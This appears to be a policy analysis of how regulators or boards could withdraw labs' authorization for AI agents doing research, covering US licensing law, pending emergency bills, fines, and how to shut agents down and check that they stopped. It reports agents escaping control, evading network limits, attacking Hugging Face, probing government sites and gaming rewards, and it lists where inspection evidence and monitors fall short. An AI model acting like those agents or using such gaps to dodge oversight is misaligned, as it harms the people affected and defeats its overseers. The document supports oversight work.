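US officials who oppose a pause are mainly worried about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the US cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead on AI.

This argument against stopping every American lab is much weaker against stopping just one, since the others would carry on. The length of a general stop also matters, though Bessent's remark implies that a pause of any length would be equally fatal. If a Chinese lab worked at m = 2 throughout, a 90-day stop would set the American labs back about two months, which is serious only if their lead is about that short or if the stop keeps being extended.

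Many people at the labs want to slow down, but only if other labs do too. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), and Pistillo and colleagues give a later count of 1,386. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): outside evaluators embedded in each company, common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wrote that companies would give up neither commercial advantage nor the American lead if they slowed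 down together.

The last part is hard to accept without the third step. Labs that slow down equally keep their relative positions, but a year or two is far longer than 90 days, and a Chinese lab outside the agreement could use all of that time. Amodei is not proposing to halt training, so the loss would be smaller than in a full stop, but how much smaller depends on limits nobody has set.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same day that he agreed and would match the commitment on evaluators. Lau and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but promised nothing similar. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit the evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

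Axios calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each lab would prefer to race even if it knew the others had stopped, so it would break any agreement it could break in secret. The labs' leaders describe a milder problem, saying they would gladly stop if they could be sure everyone else had. That problem is easier to solve because it requires trustworthy information more than punishment. A regulator can't tell from the leaders' statements which problem it faces, so it would be wise to plan for a true prisoner's dilemma.

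Some critics don't trust the companies to manage this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when the essay appeared. A slowdown that kept every lab in its place would benefit the leader. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, which are close to what the company now says it supports. Karpf also argues that nothing about AI's future, including the race, is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. These objections are reasons for someone other than the labs to decide, but they leave open whether slowing down is a good idea.

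Antitrust rules generally forbid competitors to agree to limit what they produce. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that these rules might prevent companies from voluntarily coordinating a pause, even if they could verify it. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Within days of the essay's publication, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

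The subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed on something, and public statements of support for an essay may not be enough. The suit could still discourage the companies from discussing the details they would have to settle for a shared slowdown, such as how large a training run to allow and when to resume.

A regulator that refused authorization to every lab would avoid most of the difficulty of getting rivals to agree to stop, because it could order them to. A board that stopped its own lab's agents without consulting rivals would avoid it too, but its lab would bear all the losses from stopping alone. In November, Amodei moved closer to the first approach by proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

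## What the law does when an authorization lapses or is refused

If a regulator refused to renew a lab's authorization, the lab's agents would probably keep running at first. Under ordinary US law, the lab could keep using them while the regulator considered its application, and perhaps longer if the lab went to court. No federal permit for automated AI research exists, so the best guide is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets the general rules for federal agencies.

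### A refused renewal, step by step

Suppose a federal agency granted the permission that ends on June 30 under a statute with no special rules on renewal, and the lab applies to renew it in March. The 1946 Act requires the agency to decide "within a reasonable time" but sets no deadline in days. If June 30 passes without a decision, the old permission stays in force.

In October, the agency's staff refuse the renewal. The agency must promptly notify the lab and briefly state its grounds. If the agency has an internal appeal, the lab can use it, and the permission normally continues until the agency's decision is final. Suppose the decision becomes final in January.

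Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to revoke or suspend a permission early must usually first tell the holder in writing what the holder did wrong and give it a chance to comply. The agency can skip this step if the violation was deliberate, or if public health, interest or safety requires. A regulator acting after an accident would presumably rely on the safety exception. The Act does not list a refusal to renew among the actions that require a chance to comply, though a regulator might offer one anyway.

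After the final refusal, the lab can sue. Suing doesn't suspend the refusal, but the lab can ask the court for a stay, a temporary order that would keep its old permission in effect during the case. Judges consider how likely the lab is to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later victory couldn't repair, and how a stay would affect other people and the public interest.

The more a lab has come to rely on its agents, the better its argument for keeping them during a lawsuit. A lab that would lose two thirds of its output, and then some of its best researchers, can make a strong case that winning a year later would be too late. The regulator would answer that the public interest outweighs the lab's losses, and courts often defer to agencies on technical questions of safety.

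If the court refuses a stay and the lab runs its agents anyway, it faces whatever penalty the statute sets. In this invented case, the penalty would apply no sooner than six months after the expiry date.

### Why an expired licence can stay in force

Section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code allows the agents to keep running after June 30. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity has made a "timely and sufficient application" for renewal, the licence does not expire until the agency has made a final decision on it. Congress defined "license" to include permits, approvals and any "other form of permission," so calling the document an authorization would not avoid the rule.

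The Indian Point nuclear plant, north of New York City, shows how long a licence can stay in force past its end date while a renewal application is pending. The licence for its Unit 2 reactor was due to expire on September 28, 2013, and the licence for Unit 3 on December 12, 2015. The owner, Entergy, applied to renew both in April 2007. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules keep a reactor's licence in force during the review if the owner applies at least five years before it ends, and Entergy had done so. New York State and environmental groups fought the renewal, and the commission did not issue new licences until September 2018. By then, Unit 2 had run for almost five years past its original end date, and Unit 3 for almost three.

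None of this was improper. The commission kept inspecting Indian Point and eventually found it fit to continue operating. The commission never closed the plant. Entergy shut the reactors early, in 2020 and 2021, under a 2017 settlement with the state.

A company that applied on time shouldn't suffer because the agency is slow. Without the rule, an agency could close a business by not acting on its application, and would never have to give reasons that a court could examine.

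The rule suits reactors better than AI research, because a reactor does much the same thing in its forty-fifth year as in its fortieth. If agents take over work as fast as they did at Anthropic in 2026 and a regulator takes a year to decide on a renewal, the old permission could end up covering work nobody imagined when it was granted, done by models that didn't exist then. The regulator might limit this by naming specific models in the permission, but the lab would then need a new permission every few months.

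### What a default-off statute would have to say

Congress would have to set section 558(c) aside for an authorization to end on its expiry date in every case. Under section 559 of the same title, a later statute changes these rules only if it "does so expressly." Giving each authorization an end date would therefore probably not be enough, because a court could read the date and section 558(c) together, as with Indian Point. Courts don't require particular wording, but the safe course is to write that an authorization ends on its date "notwithstanding section 558(c)," even if an application is pending.

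An agency without such a statute could partly achieve the same result on its own. The rule keeps a permission in force only if the lab's application is timely and sufficient under the agency's own rules, so the agency could require labs to apply six months ahead and submit demanding evidence. The agency could also authorize one training run at a time, since a single project is less clearly a continuing activity. But a court might strike down requirements that looked designed to make a sufficient application impossible, and under either method the agents would keep running whenever a lab applied properly and the agency was late to decide.

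Without the rule, a hostile or understaffed regulator could stop a lab by doing nothing, which is the problem the rule was meant to solve. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the regulator's decision well before the authorization expires, requiring written reasons, and letting the lab ask a court to order a decision. But Congress should not make a missed deadline count as approval, because the authorization would then no longer be default-off.

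### Two bills for emergencies

Two bills from July 2026 would give federal officials power to stop an AI model. Both show how Congress might handle orders, appeals and penalties, though neither would create a permission that labs have to renew.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of such a model if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." Such a risk is a present or impending one that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful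 human oversight, or a model evading control.

An order could be limited to "particular purposes or uses." The Secretary could therefore forbid a lab to use a model for AI research while allowing all other uses, which is the closest either bill comes to revoking authorization for automated research.

Such an order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This matters for automated research because one model often helps train the next. Earlier models and other companies' agents would stay available unless the Secretary named them too, so a lab might fall back on an earlier model or rent agents from a rival to replace some of its lost capacity.

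Under the bill, the Secretary starts with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close, in which case that chance comes afterwards. The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary has 30 days to rule and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

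A provisional order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. A company that asked for a hearing immediately could shorten this to about 37 days. To continue the stop, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time. Without a renewal, the longest stop is 135 days.

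Nobody could challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had issued a final one. A lawsuit against a final order would not pause it, and the court could grant a stay only if it determined that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. That standard is harder for a lab to meet than the one for an ordinary stay, which requires only a good chance of winning.

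The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their AI systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a "covered incident." These incidents include an AI system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or escaping control. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

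These triggers are much lower than those in the FRONTIER Act, but the Secretary can't act until something has happened. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped AI might have qualified as a loss of control. OpenAI could have objected that the bill excludes what happens in structured testing, and the dispute would then have been over whether that exclusion still applies once the AI has left the test. The attack would probably not have met the FRONTIER Act's threshold of a billion dollars or 50 casualties.

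The Kill Switch Act is also less clear about research inside a lab. It applies to companies that sell access to a costly AI system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would not cover a company that sold nothing. The Secretary could order a covered company to stop running the system, which would stop any research agents based on it. It is uncertain whether this power covers a model the company has never sold, and the listed powers do not mention training.

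A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in effect in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request fails. The company can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill doesn't address whether that court may pause the order, so the court's ordinary power to grant a stay would presumably apply.

One passage in the Kill Switch Act comes close to describing a rollback. When writing the shutdown rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated system whose steps include moving operations that depend on the AI "to a backup system or an earlier version." If the final rules required this, labs would need a working fallback model before any emergency. The bill does not address whether their staff could do research with that model.

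The arrangements also differ in what happens if officials do nothing further:

| Arrangement | Result if the authority makes no further decision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary federal licence with a renewal application pending | Agents keep running |
| Default-off authorization | Agents stop on the expiry date |
| Final order under the FRONTIER Act | Agents may resume after 90 days |
| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act | Agents stay off, since the bill sets no end date |

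The FRONTIER Act is nearly the reverse of a default-off authorization, because officials have to justify every 90 days of a stoppage while the lab never has to justify running its agents. That may be right for an emergency power, which a government could easily abuse, but it would suit a slow problem such as cognitive debt poorly, because no single day presents an imminent catastrophe.

### How the FRONTIER Act could obstruct a research permit

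Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a company's development or use of a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block any other federal action taken on that ground.

Many refusals would fall outside the clause. Suppose Congress later created a renewable research permission, and the regulator refused a renewal because the lab's researchers couldn't explain their own experiments. The clause wouldn't apply, because that isn't a finding of imminent catastrophe. But if the regulator refused because the agents seemed likely to cause mass deaths within weeks, the lab could argue that only the Commerce Secretary had the power to act, and only for 45 or 90 days at a time.

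This gives the regulator an incentive to understate the danger in its written reasons. A later Congress could easily fix this by referring to section 8 in the research permission, because the bill makes an exception for any law that "expressly refers to" that section. The AI Kill Switch Act would need the same reference if both bills passed, and the July text doesn't have one.

States might lose the option of requiring a permit. The FRONTIER Act would bar them from imposing new obligations on developers in certain areas, including outside assessment of how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The bill's description of that area mentions requirements to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of developing a model. A California permit for automated research that depended on an outside assessment would probably fall within it. The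 bill would let the federal government stop research in emergencies, but would not create a federal permit for ordinary times and would make it harder for states to create their own.

### What defying an order would cost

The Kill Switch Act allows civil penalties of up to $20 million for each day that a company violates an order. The bill sets no fixed length for orders, but a company that violated one for 90 days, the length of a final order under the FRONTIER Act, could be fined up to $1.8 billion. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, so the maximum fine would be about 0.1% of the company's value.

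The fine is better compared with what the company would lose by obeying. A 90-day stop could cost Anthropic about $5.4 billion in revenue, on the earlier rough estimate. If more than a third of that revenue would have been profit, paying the fine is cheaper than obeying, even if the company is certain to be caught. To match the full $5.4 billion in lost revenue, the fine would have to be $60 million a day, or $120 million a day if the company had an even chance of being caught.

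The FRONTIER Act limits the civil penalty to $10 million a day for each violation, or $900 million over 90 days. A company might commit several violations at once, and ten would raise the limit to $9 billion over the same period. The bill doesn't define what counts as one violation when thousands of agents are running, so a lab's lawyers couldn't be sure of the maximum.

The criminal penalties are a much stronger deterrent. Anyone who willfully violates an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, or willfully directs or induces someone else to, could be imprisoned for up to ten years and fined up to $1 million per violation. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but an executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally. Ordinary researchers would also have a strong personal reason to refuse an instruction to restart the agents. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person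 acted willfully, which would be hard if the lab had found a plausible reading of the order that allowed its conduct, so the penalties are most effective at deterring open defiance.

Courts could also go beyond the fines in the bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general could get a court order requiring compliance without first proving irreparable harm. The Kill Switch Act also allows the government to sue for appropriate relief. A company that disobeyed the resulting order would be in contempt, and a judge could raise the fines until it complied. Few large American companies openly defy court orders for 90 days, so a lab probably couldn't avoid complying by paying $1.8 billion. The low figure matters more for violations that nobody has discovered, and discovering them depends on whether anyone can check that the agents have stopped.

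### Where the bills stand

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires and would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

The FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925 and has five original cosponsors, from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress's chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone.

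The Senate had its own bills, including one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley, but none had a timetable for a vote, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his kill switch bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, according to Touchberry (2026) in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls it the AI Emergency Button Act. It is separate from Lieu's bill, which the press also called a kill switch.

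A new Congress could reintroduce any of these texts. To pass one in the last month of the old Congress, both chambers would have to move faster than either had on AI all year.

### Approval without a licensing law

While Congress debated, the Trump administration began to influence when labs could release models. Executive Order 14409, dated June 2 (Lemon 2026, *Trump's AI Order Is Strategic, Not Merely Deregulatory*), set up voluntary early access to frontier models for the government. It asks developers to share certain models up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that a draft had allowed 90 days and that some people feared the voluntary review would turn into licensing.

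The order explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security, another legal publication, argues that the president couldn't have created it by order alone. The administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and courts would quickly have blocked a permit system without one.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because every lab has now seen what can happen to one that doesn't cooperate.

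The center is a left-leaning advocacy group and a frequent critic of Trump, and two episodes in one summer are a small sample. Still, a company that holds back a finished product until officials agree acts much as it would under a licence, the main difference being that it has fewer rights. Nobody outside the process knows what standard a model must meet, how long officials may take, or how a company could appeal.

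The administration finished its framework for these reviews in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Also in August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one exemption. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that even the list of models the framework covers was still unknown. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two sources aren't independent.

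The reported reviews concern model releases, so a lab that agreed to delay a launch could still use the model for automated research during the delay, and might even have more computing power for it. Export controls might affect use inside a company, because US rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export. They could force a lab to restrict which researchers used a model, but they're an awkward substitute for a rule about research.

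On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised strong internal controls, independent external auditors to check that the controls work, and board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it carries no legal penalty. Its text says it "may make sense to codify" the steps later. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

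If a lab wanted to require its own renewable permission for automated research, a board committee that already received independent audits would be a sensible body to grant it. Section 558(c) applies only to government agencies, so the board could make the permission end on a fixed date without Congress, though it could also reverse that decision at any time.

The FRONTIER Act would make such a promise slightly harder to break. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the framework would have to cover decisions on whether to use a model internally. A lab that wrote a default-off permission into its framework and then ignored it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. But the lab could also lawfully amend the framework, though it would have to publish its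 reasons within 30 days, which would be embarrassing.

### Models that never leave the company in Europe

The European Commission has had power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Those rules apply mainly to models that companies place on the EU market. The Act exempts research and development on a model before its release. Under recital 97, an explanatory passage, the duties also should not apply to a company's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service" to others and don't affect people's rights.

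A lab might rely on that passage for its research agents, but the argument is weaker if the agents write most of the code for models the lab sells, because they then seem essential to its product. Recitals guide interpretation but don't bind anyone by themselves, and no court appears to have ruled on the point. A lab that used an unreleased model only in California would have a simpler defense, since it wouldn't have placed that model on the European market.

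The Act gives the Commission more power over development when the resulting model is for sale in Europe. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from a model's development. The Commission could reasonably ask how a lab had supervised the agents that built such a model, and whether people had checked their work. If it found a serious risk, it could request safeguards, and it could fine a lab that ignored the request up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For Anthropic, 3% of four times its third-quarter revenue would be about $2 billion, close to the 90-day fine under the AI Kill Switch Act.

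None of this is a research permission that could lapse. The Commission's strongest measure is to restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. A lab would lose customers as a result, which gives it good reason to cooperate, but if it accepted that loss it could keep using the same model for research in San Francisco.

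## Stopping the agents and checking that they have stopped

An order to stop has no effect until engineers at the lab carry it out. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, even a lab that wants to obey has to work out what to turn off and in what sequence. The authority that issued the order then needs a way to check that the agents have stopped.

### Turning the agents off

The lab first needs a list of every agent, showing which model it runs on, what it is doing and whether the authorization covered that task. A list of only the sessions that people opened would miss the subagents that agents start. Pistillo and colleagues also quote a judgment that internal agents plausibly have "the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments," which are copies running without the company's approval. Staff should therefore compare the list with what the lab's chips are running.

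Staff then block new jobs and end the ones in progress. Training runs save their progress at intervals, so if a run saves every two hours, stopping it abruptly loses an hour of work on average. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database is worse, because it may leave the data unusable. A person should finish or reverse such work, and a lab that knows when its authorization expires can start doing so early. If the authority suspects sabotage, the lab may have to cut the agents off immediately and accept the damage, since a grace period would give them time to do more harm.

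Ending even one run can take hours. A Beijing News report by 吴 (2026), *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, describes an OpenAI training agent that got around limits on its network access on September 20. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but ended the run only after about two and a half hours. Under the rule described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff should pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. The reviewers may have blocked the agent well before they ended the run.

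Ending an agent's process leaves its passwords and keys working, so the lab also has to cancel those. This is simple if each agent has its own account, but harder if agents work through the accounts of the researchers who started them, because the researchers still need access. Researchers can also break a ban by accident, for example by opening a coding agent out of habit, so the lab would need controls to prevent this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar controls, which the company is building to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it now uses.

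Some AI has to keep running, above all the monitors. If a lab switched them off too, it couldn't see what the agents still winding down were doing. At OpenAI, automated detectors check every token (a small piece of text) that a monitored model produces, and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Monitors mostly need to read, so a lab can exempt them without letting them change code or launch experiments. Agents that patch security flaws are harder to exempt because they have to write code, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon.

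The lab and the authority also have to decide what to do with models the agents helped build. If the authorization merely lapsed, the agents' earlier work was legitimate, and the lab could reasonably keep using and selling those models. If the authority revoked it over suspected sabotage, every model the suspect agents worked on is in doubt. At a lab where agents write 90% of the code, that could mean every recent model. A workable rule would be to quarantine only the training runs that the suspect agents changed, which requires a record of who changed what.

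Labs have thrown away suspect training before. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved version. After the September incident, OpenAI decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one with more safeguards, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). Both companies noticed the problem early, and a lab that discovered sabotage a year later would have much more to discard.

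Deciding what may restart can take longer than stopping. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks its models train on, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.

### Where research ends and product work begins

Staff can do all of this only if they can tell which work the authorization covered. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up the software that runs a model for customers. A lab may use much the same software to generate a model's practice attempts in reinforcement learning, so this apparent product work would also make it cheaper to train the next model. A ban on such changes would stop a good deal of ordinary product work, but allowing them would let the lab improve its research systems through its product team.

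In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven were current or former staff of frontier companies. The interviewees disagreed about whether it was a good idea to have red lines, limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Even supporters saw problems.

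One concern raised in the interviews was that a precise limit tends to miss the danger it is meant to capture. An inspector can check a benchmark score, but an AI that passes the benchmark may be harmless. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to measure. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Interviewees also mentioned compilers that optimize code, which programmers have used for decades. These can make AI software run faster, so a loose definition of AI improving AI might include them.

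Anyone drafting an authorization faces the same choice. It could forbid agents to work on "the development of new models," which addresses the concern directly but requires staff to judge every request. Or it could bar agents from named code repositories and computing clusters, whatever the purpose. That rule would stop some harmless work and would not cover research done elsewhere, but an inspector could check compliance from logs. One former frontier-lab researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy." The second rule seems better for a stop that outsiders have to verify. But a lab that keeps product and research code in one codebase would first have to separate them.

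Another interviewee worried that a line would hold back useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. A renewable authorization partly avoids this problem because the authority can rewrite the terms at each renewal, but it doesn't help with verification, which a researcher at a frontier lab expected to be "a nightmare." Some interviewees thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. That objection is serious for a rule covering everyone who trains a model, but less serious for one covering a few large companies that already record much of what their agents do.

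Almost all the interviewees favored transparency measures, and five clearly preferred them to fixed limits. The two approaches partly overlap, because a regulator would need much of the information that transparency measures provide to decide on a renewal. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the interviewees' answers don't show what AI researchers think in general. The interviews also took place before agents led much research, and opinions may have changed since.

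### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August

The best-documented stop is the suspension that OpenAI imposed on itself in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI shut down its training service, paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the research workloads one by one to decide which could resume, and moved safety and alignment work to more secure environments first. On August 18, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

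The August limits on Astra, which confined it to higher-security environments, were not a response to the July attack. Astra played no part in that attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

In the week after those limits, other models' use of GPUs, the chips used for training, rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the 59.2% fall in use by Astra-class models. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that total use fell by only about 2%. The company sees this as evidence that computing power is flexible and will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses."

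That is probably right, but the 85% figure is easy to misread. It describes chips, and researchers presumably valued the replacement work less, or they would have been doing it already. It also covers only one week, and some of the rise might have happened anyway, because other projects may still have been recovering from the July shutdown. Astra's use was also already low, and most of its experiments between July 20 and August 6, measured by chips, were tests of the new safeguards.

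In the July shutdown, OpenAI closed a service that many projects shared, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply because teams had to rebuild their workflows before they could continue. When OpenAI restricted one class of model, the work mostly moved to other models. If a regulator restricts only one model, the lab will therefore probably switch to the next best one, which may be acceptable if the regulator is only concerned about that model. To slow the research, the regulator would have to restrict something the projects share.

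These measures did not end the use of agents in research. In mid-August, with the Astra limits in force, OpenAI's agents still ran for more total hours than its researchers worked, and experiments per active experimenter that month were the highest since the company began tracking the figure in January 2025.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that the figures describe a restriction "inside one company that wanted it to work." A lab under an order it opposed, with rivals catching up, would have more reason to look for substitutes the order didn't mention.

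### The pauses that followed

On August 31, Anthropic announced that it too had paused some training, after its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. For several weeks, it had stopped using the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models, along with outside hacking tests of those models. Most of the training had resumed by then, but some environments were still paused pending human review or better monitoring software.

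OpenAI paused again on September 25, after more incidents with its agents, some involving US government websites. This time, it stopped training its latest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued as normal. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." OpenAI expected to have to pause again.

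The September pause was closer to a withdrawal of authorization than the summer one, because it restricted how OpenAI's own staff could use its best models. It lasted four weeks. On October 23, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, now without internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

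Researchers probably continued with weaker agents during the pause. OpenAI later published success rates for the tasks that agents did in October, and the pause covered most of that month. If researchers did use weaker agents, the company ran something like a four-week trial of relying on a fallback model. It doesn't appear to have published how much its research slowed, though that figure would be better evidence on rollback than any estimate now available.

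Both companies involved outsiders in their responses, mainly to find out what had gone wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies said they would work with METR on reviews of the incidents. OpenAI also brought in Redwood Research, a safety organization, which attributed the agents' behavior to seeking high scores rather than to a longer-term scheme. None of the announcements mentions an outsider confirming that the training had stopped. The companies themselves chose what to pause, announced the pauses, and decided when to restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing."

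### What an inspector could examine

An inspector who arrived after a withdrawal would have several kinds of evidence, each with gaps.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing records | How many chips ran, when, and for which team or model | The purpose of the work, and agents rented from another company |
| Access logs | Which accounts opened research code, data and models | Agents using a researcher's account, and systems the lab doesn't log |
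| Job histories | Who or what started each run, and with which settings | Jobs with false or vague labels, and work on private computers |
| Staff interviews | Habits, workarounds and pressure from managers | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to say |
| Site visits | Undeclared chips, and machines that don't match the records | Rented computing elsewhere, and the purpose of a running program |

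Total computing use would be a poor guide to whether the agents have stopped. In August, OpenAI's total hardly changed while one class of model lost more than half of its chips. An inspector needs the total broken down by model and purpose, but that breakdown depends on labels written mostly by the lab itself. Cloud companies that rent chips to the lab could at least confirm the quantities from their own records.

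Large-scale cheating would be hard to hide because running many agents takes a lot of computing power. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the company's list prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. At those rates, a research staff of 1,000 would use at least $940,000 worth a day. If nearly all of that usage disappeared from the records, and no similar bill appeared from another supplier, the lab would probably have stopped most of its agents. A few dozen agents working on the hardest problems could still escape notice, and they might matter more to the lab than thousands doing routine work.

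Job histories are too long for anyone to read in full, but an inspector can read a random sample. If 1% of jobs break the rules, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A sample of 50, the number of flagged transcripts that people at Anthropic read each week, has about a 39% chance. If one job in 10,000 breaks the rules, the inspector needs a sample of about 30,000 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the history is complete and that the inspector recognizes any violation in the sample.

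That last assumption is doubtful. Anthropic found that its own reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left the environments in use too long. An inspector should therefore look at the warnings staff dismissed as well as those they acted on.

The lab's output is another check. Agents have greatly increased the amount of code that engineers ship, so if a lab kept merging code at the same rate after its authorization was withdrawn, its agents would probably still be running. It might instead be merging code that agents wrote before the deadline, but that would run out eventually. A fall in output would be weaker evidence that the agents had stopped, because the lab could slow its visible work and keep agents running on projects hidden from outsiders.

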